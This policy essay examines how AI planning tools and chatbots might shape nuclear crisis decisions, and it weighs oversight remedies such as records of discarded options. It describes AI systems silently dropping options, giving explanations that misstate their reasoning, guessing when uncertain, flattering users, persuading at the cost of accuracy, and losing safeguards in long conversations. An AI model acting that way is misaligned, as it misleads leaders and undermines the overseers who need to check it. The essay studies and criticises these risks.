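The major nuclear states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for putting human control into practice, and the Arms Control Association finds no active talks among them on how to do so. Scholars have proposed institutions that a government could set up on its own. No government has tested them in a nuclear crisis, so the case for each is theoretical.

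Mitja Sienknecht, who studies responsibility for decisions to use force, proposes an AI oversight body. One reason for such a body is that people may treat AI systems as capable of bearing responsibility and so let leaders "off the moral hook", as Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"*. A standing body would make particular people answerable for how a system is used.

In a crisis lasting minutes, the body would have no time to meet, so its influence would depend on work it had already done. It could have tested the planning tool on past crises, required an officer's approval before the tool discarded any option, or kept the tool out of nuclear planning. In a crisis lasting days, its members could examine the discarded options and tell the president directly about any they thought should be reconsidered.

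The main objection is that the body would be another adviser that knows more than the president. It would need secret data from the organisations it was checking, and the president would have to trust its judgment about software that few people understand. The body could also become inactive. If it met only when the defence secretary wanted it to, it would be least active under the leaders who most need it. A Pentagon inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that a senior steering committee on preventing civilian harm had stopped meeting and that the programme had lost staff, although federal law requires part of the programme.

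### Changing the group around the leader

Yee-Kuang Heng, of the University of Tokyo, proposes training the people who make these decisions and restructuring the groups they work in. Training could teach a president and the national security adviser to ask which options the tool rejected and which forecasts led it to reject them. Restructuring could mean having some advisers write their own list of options before they see the tool's, or assigning one adviser to argue against the tool's ranking.

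In a crisis lasting minutes, only training would help much. There would be no time to split a group in two, but a president who has practised asking one question may remember to ask it. In a crisis lasting several days, two groups could work separately and then compare their lists of options. Cheney's request to his own aides during the Gulf crisis was a small version of this.

The strongest reason to doubt this remedy is that leaders can defeat it. Nobody can force a president to attend a drill, and the kind of leader Jost describes, who sees well-informed officials as a political threat, will not welcome an official whose job is to disagree. The two groups might also rely on the same faulty data and leave out the same options.

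### A minimal standard

Osonde Osoba, an AI researcher, proposes a minimal governance standard. A short list of basic requirements is easier to agree on and enforce than a full set of rules. For a tool that drafts options, the list might require realistic testing, a named person responsible for the tool's settings, and a display that always shows how many options the tool has discarded.

Of these remedies, this one best suits a crisis lasting minutes, because engineers can build the requirements into the software beforehand. For example, the display could always include "do not launch" without anyone having to remember to add it. In a slower crisis, officers could also check whether the situation still resembled the ones in the tests, and stop using the tool if it did not.

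A tool that meets a minimal standard can still fail in a real crisis. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing as Mysyshyn that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce substantially different outputs. Rare faults are also hard to find. If a tool wrongly drops the best option in one crisis out of 20, a test with ten simulated crises would have a 60 per cent chance of missing the fault, and cutting that chance to 5 per cent would take about 60 simulations. Testing on that scale needs money and staff. The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that military AI works in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

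### Records of discarded options

A record would list every option the tool or the staff considered and, for each one removed, who or what removed it, when, and the stated reason. It would also keep the software version and the data used, so that someone could rerun the request. A person could then notice a missing option without having to think of it themselves.

Some bills before Congress move in this direction. The Senate committee's text would require records of "target selection data and logic". Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require records of decision-making and target selection for review after an attack, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Both proposals are mainly about weapons and targets, so if the conventional option in the example disappeared before anyone selected a target for it, the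 records might not mention it. A review after the nuclear strike would also come too late to inform the president's decision.

In a crisis lasting minutes, the president would need a single line on the briefing saying "Two options discarded, wait and conventional attack, because of forecast losses." Anyone could read it in a few seconds and ask to have an option restored. In a crisis lasting several days, the staff could read the full record, question the forecasts, and ask another command whether it had the missing aircraft. The record would also give a rival adviser or an oversight body something specific to check.

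The main objection is that the software's stated reason for removing an option may not be the real one. Chapa warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how complex systems produced a recommendation. A language model can also give a fluent explanation that does not match the process behind its answer. This makes records less useful for assigning blame. The objection is weaker during a crisis, because a president who learns that the software removed a conventional attack from the list can ask the generals about that option without knowing why it was removed.

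In the shortest crises, a record of rejected options could be too long for the president to read. If a tool rejected 200 options and each took ten seconds to read, the full list would take 33 minutes, longer than the 15 minutes in the Nuclear Biscuit simulation. Someone would have to choose which rejected options to show the president, and would gain much of the power that the record was supposed to limit. Staff could reduce that power with a fixed rule, such as always showing the best rejected option that avoids nuclear use and the best one that delays a decision. Whoever wrote the rule would still shape the choice, but they would have to write it before the crisis, when other officials could object.

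## Arguments over whether AI strengthens advisers' influence

The proposed remedies assume that AI systems will narrow a leader's choice, but scholars disagree about whether they will. Some expect leaders to become more dependent on what their subordinates send them. Others think AI will help leaders question it, or that influence will pass to the people who build and connect the software. Several of these scholars took part in a project in which each researcher looked for a risk or an opportunity in using AI to decide on war, according to the Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025). Their papers mostly discuss what could happen at the top of the chain of advice and offer little evidence of what has happened.

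### Leaders who can only approve

Erskine and Miller expect leaders to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons but lose much of their control over it. They warn that leaders may end up "merely endorsing" authoritative outputs they can neither understand nor audit. One reason is automation bias, and another is that language models' output reads as if it came from weighing the evidence, although in Erskine and Miller's view the models only predict which words are likely to come next. That description understates the ability of current models, which can work through hard problems step by step. But a leader who mistakes fluent prose for sound judgement still has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

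Erskine and Miller also summarise a paper by Toni Erskine and Jenny Davis on how the state itself changes as AI systems spread through its decision-making. Erskine and Davis call this "Borgs in the org", and argue that it could weaken the state's ability to examine its past decisions and change how it makes them. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, an official British inquiry reviewed how the government had decided on war. If a model had ranked a diplomatic option last, an inquiry might find the ranking but not the reason for it, and the next leader could receive another unexplained ranking.

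Small losses can also add up as information passes up to a leader. If a low-confidence warning has to pass through four AI-written summaries, and each keeps it 90 per cent of the time, it reaches the leader only 66 per cent of the time. Human aides drop such warnings too, so the argument holds only if AI summaries drop them more often than human ones do, or if there are more AI summaries for a warning to pass through. Its supporters have not shown that either is true.

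Simulated futures could also make leaders less doubtful. A staff can now generate a detailed, illustrated story of a crisis over Taiwan that ends in a nuclear strike. A leader who sees several versions may come to think that ending is likely, even though it recurs only because the staff kept asking for it. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by creating illusions of certainty. Its real-world comparisons are with reported uses of AI for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, far below the level of a head of government. A vivid simulation of enemy retaliation could just as easily frighten a leader into restraint, so the effect depends heavily on who picks the scenario.

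### Tools that challenge the advice

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) are slightly more hopeful in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. At the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they took a group of technology and regional experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They concluded that an AI assistant could argue against the group's preferred strategy, suggest ideas nobody else had raised and check that the group had considered every major alternative. It might also counter anchoring, the tendency to fixate on whichever option comes first. This would be useful because the order of the options mattered a good deal in the Iran surveys.

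The same assistant could also keep people from speaking up. One expert compared having an AI system at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An analyst who thinks the system knows everything may not dare to contradict it, and the group could then settle on the system's assessment faster than it would on a person's.

Erskine and Miller describe another optimistic account, in which the philosopher Karina Vold suggests that AI could help commanders by limiting and prioritising courses of action, helping them picture a situation, and offsetting fatigue. A shorter list helps a commander who has one hour and cannot study fifty plans. But the president then receives that shortened list, and might have preferred a plan that the software ranked too low to include. AI could therefore improve a commander's judgement while leaving the president with less choice.

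Leo Keay, writing in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* for the British defence think tank RUSI, thinks AI is more useful for mapping the many ways a crisis could unfold than for predicting which one will happen. He ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China in 2030. Countries tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their own survival was in doubt. This use was usually limited and rarely brought a decisive victory.

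Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players and treats the agreement as support for the simulations. But he had given the model military doctrine, historical cases and insights from earlier wargames, so the results may match partly because both methods drew on the same ideas. He also imagines AI analysts examining millions of scenarios. No leader could read them all, so someone would still control which ones the leader sees.

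### Influence for the people who connect the systems

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) divide the people around an AI system into three groups. Developers create the system, integrators fit it into the government's existing work, and users, such as ministers and generals, act on its output. Integrators include project managers, lawyers and interface designers, and few people notice them while things go well.

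Integrators have bargaining power because nobody can use the system properly without them. Müller and colleagues consider it largely an open question whether integrators could use that power to change decisions about war. The system's users are few and powerful, and can overrule or dismiss integrators. As an example of politicians overriding experts, Müller and colleagues mention that Congress bought Abrams tanks the US Army did not want. I expect integrators to have the most influence before a crisis, when they choose settings that leaders don't know about and so can't reverse.

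Bad choices by integrators are also hard to discover. Müller and colleagues contrast AI advice with encryption, which has clearly failed if the enemy reads a message and acts on it. If leaders follow AI advice to start a war, nobody can check whether different advice would have led to peace.

Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, examines the companies that supply the data, computing power, energy, connections and skilled staff that AI depends on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold an estimated 70 per cent of the global cloud infrastructure market. She argues that American technology companies can increasingly coerce, influence or offer incentives to smaller states deciding whether to use force. A company could, for instance, withdraw a service during a conflict. If a small country's planners need a foreign company's cloud to run an operation, they may mark the operation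 "not feasible" once the company objects, or never plan it.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, makes a similar point about the United States, arguing that national security there increasingly depends on technology firms' business decisions and ethical standards. But Washington has more power to resist these firms, and its dispute with Anthropic did not stop it from using the company's model against Iran. Hammond-Errey's argument is more convincing for the smaller states she has in mind.

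### Rival agencies with rival systems

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which see one another as competitors. Erskine and Miller think these organisations will probably adopt their own AI systems, so a president in a nuclear crisis might receive conflicting AI assessments. Officials might instead merge the assessments into one, which could contain only what every agency accepts. Erskine and Miller expect the competing systems to make it even harder for the president to understand the advice. In the agenda-setter model, though, such rivalry would help the president if officials do not settle the conflict before it reaches the president.

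The independence of the systems also matters. If two systems each misjudge a crisis 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong together only 1 per cent of the time. If half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw in data they share, both are wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Adding a third system with the same flaw would hardly lower the chance that all of them are wrong. A president who saw three agencies' systems agree would be much more confident than the evidence justified.

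Erskine and Miller give no data on which models or sources the agencies share. Two agencies might run different companies' models on the same mistaken intelligence report, or the same commercial model on different reports. Either arrangement would catch only some errors.

Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded agencies to build the most capable systems, and they expect each system to reflect its builders' assumptions. If the Defense Department has the best one, it could gain even more influence in a crisis. The State Department could narrow the gap by buying a good commercial model, but it would still depend on the Defense Department's data.

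### Counting ships and judging politics

AI could widen the gap in certainty that Schub found between military and political advice. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds in settled institutional conditions that war may not provide. Decisions to start wars provide especially poor training data because, as Müller and colleagues point out, each typically involves a new enemy, and there is only one such decision per war, compared with many decisions to use force.

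It is easier to train a model on insurgent attacks than on nuclear crises, because there have been many attacks and very few nuclear crises. Between 2019 and 2021, American intelligence officers in Afghanistan worked on a model called Raven Sentry that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70 per cent accuracy. If a president's staff relied on what their software did best, they might give the president exact figures for ships and fuel, but only a vague paragraph on whether the enemy's leader could risk backing down.

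Language models complicate this argument because they can process speeches and diplomatic cables, and they write about politics as fluently as about ships. Briefings written with them may give political questions plenty of space, but may also make a guess about an enemy's resolve look as reliable as a count of its fleet. An honest human expert might have written "we cannot tell" instead of guessing. Müller and colleagues cite 2025 research on the tendency of language models to give a wrong answer when they should express uncertainty.

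AI also creates new political uncertainty. During the Carnegie exercise, the experts received fictional intelligence that China had taken people out of its decision-making. They then found China's intentions very hard to read because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. An adviser could therefore make a president more likely to retaliate by mentioning that the weapon used AI.

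### Who gets the time that AI saves

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, argued in November 2023 that AI could make commanders' decisions faster and better. In the Carnegie exercise, AI slowed the discussion. When Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the experts a hypothetical assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended those options, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room.

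These experts did more than endorse the AI's output, which counts against the most pessimistic view. But they had come to discuss AI, so they had more reason than usual to question it, and they weren't under pressure to give a real president an answer. In Whyte's simulations, where AI was only a tactical aid, participants behaved much as people normally do in a crisis.

Even if AI saves time, the leader may not get it. If planners finish in two hours instead of eight, the president could use the other six to order a different option. But the planners could also spend them refining the option they prefer, or the commander could attack sooner. Only the first of these gives the president more choice. Vold's point about fatigue suggests that some of the time might be best used for sleep.

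Other uses of AI could take away any time leaders gain. The Carnegie experts considered a scenario in which a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would have to check the video while the public and Congress demanded a tougher response, and proof that it was fake might come too late to calm them. That pressure could narrow the US president's options even if advisers had left none out.

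### A prime minister's second opinion

A leader who doubts the official advice can also consult a commercial chatbot. In an interview published on 3 August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, said he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat "for a second opinion". According to Danh (2025) in *AI in government?*, he gave these examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

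Swedish Prime Minister Kristersson was criticised for using AI in his role. The Guardian's *‘We didn’t vote for ChatGPT’* (2025) reports that a newspaper accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher based in Sweden, objected that AI reflects the views of the people who built it. His spokesman replied that the prime minister did not enter security-sensitive information, according to Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*, which quotes The Guardian's report. The case is rare public evidence of a head of government using AI, but it concerns ordinary policy and does not show that a chatbot changed any decision.

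Kristersson asked good questions, because asking whether to do the complete opposite is a way to look for an option that officials have left out. But the spokesman's reply shows the limits of this method. In a military crisis, the facts that determine whether an option is feasible are mostly secret, so a public chatbot can suggest an alternative but cannot check whether it would work. The leader would still have to take the idea to the generals, who would at least have to explain any objections.

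Dignum's objection fits the view that influence is moving to AI's builders, because a leader who avoids officials' framing by consulting AI comes to rely on a company's framing instead. Using two suppliers may help if their answers differ. Müller and colleagues also worry about secret or unofficial use, which they compare with American officials' use of the Signal messaging app in 2025 to discuss an attack in Yemen, in a chat that accidentally included a journalist. A leader who finds the government's own system awkward may turn to the public version, which lacks the checks that integrators added. Advisers also cannot correct a chatbot's mistake if they don't know that the leader has read it.

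### Flattery and persuasion

Commercial chatbots can also be too agreeable. Müller and colleagues say that developers tune language models to give pleasing and convincing answers, which may reinforce users' existing beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. In the paper's experiments, flattering answers about personal conflicts made participants surer that they were in the right, and participants trusted the flattering models more.

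A president arguing with the Joint Chiefs may want to hear that he is right, as someone quarrelling with a friend might, although a nuclear crisis is a very different situation. A chatbot that flattered him would weaken his advisers' influence and leave him worse informed, an outcome that neither the pessimists nor the optimists emphasise. The chatbot's answer probably depends on how the question is worded. Kristersson asked for the opposite view, but a president who asked "Am I right to distrust the generals?" would be inviting a yes. The advice may also change as the conversation goes on, because long exchanges can weaken a model's safeguards, as Müller and colleagues note.

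AI models can change people's minds as well as confirm their views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Whoever trains or instructs a leader's chatbot could therefore push the leader towards a policy without being identified as a source of advice.

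The participants were members of the public, with no foreign minister or general present to contradict the model. Leaders usually have such advisers with them, but a leader who consults a chatbot alone gives up that protection.
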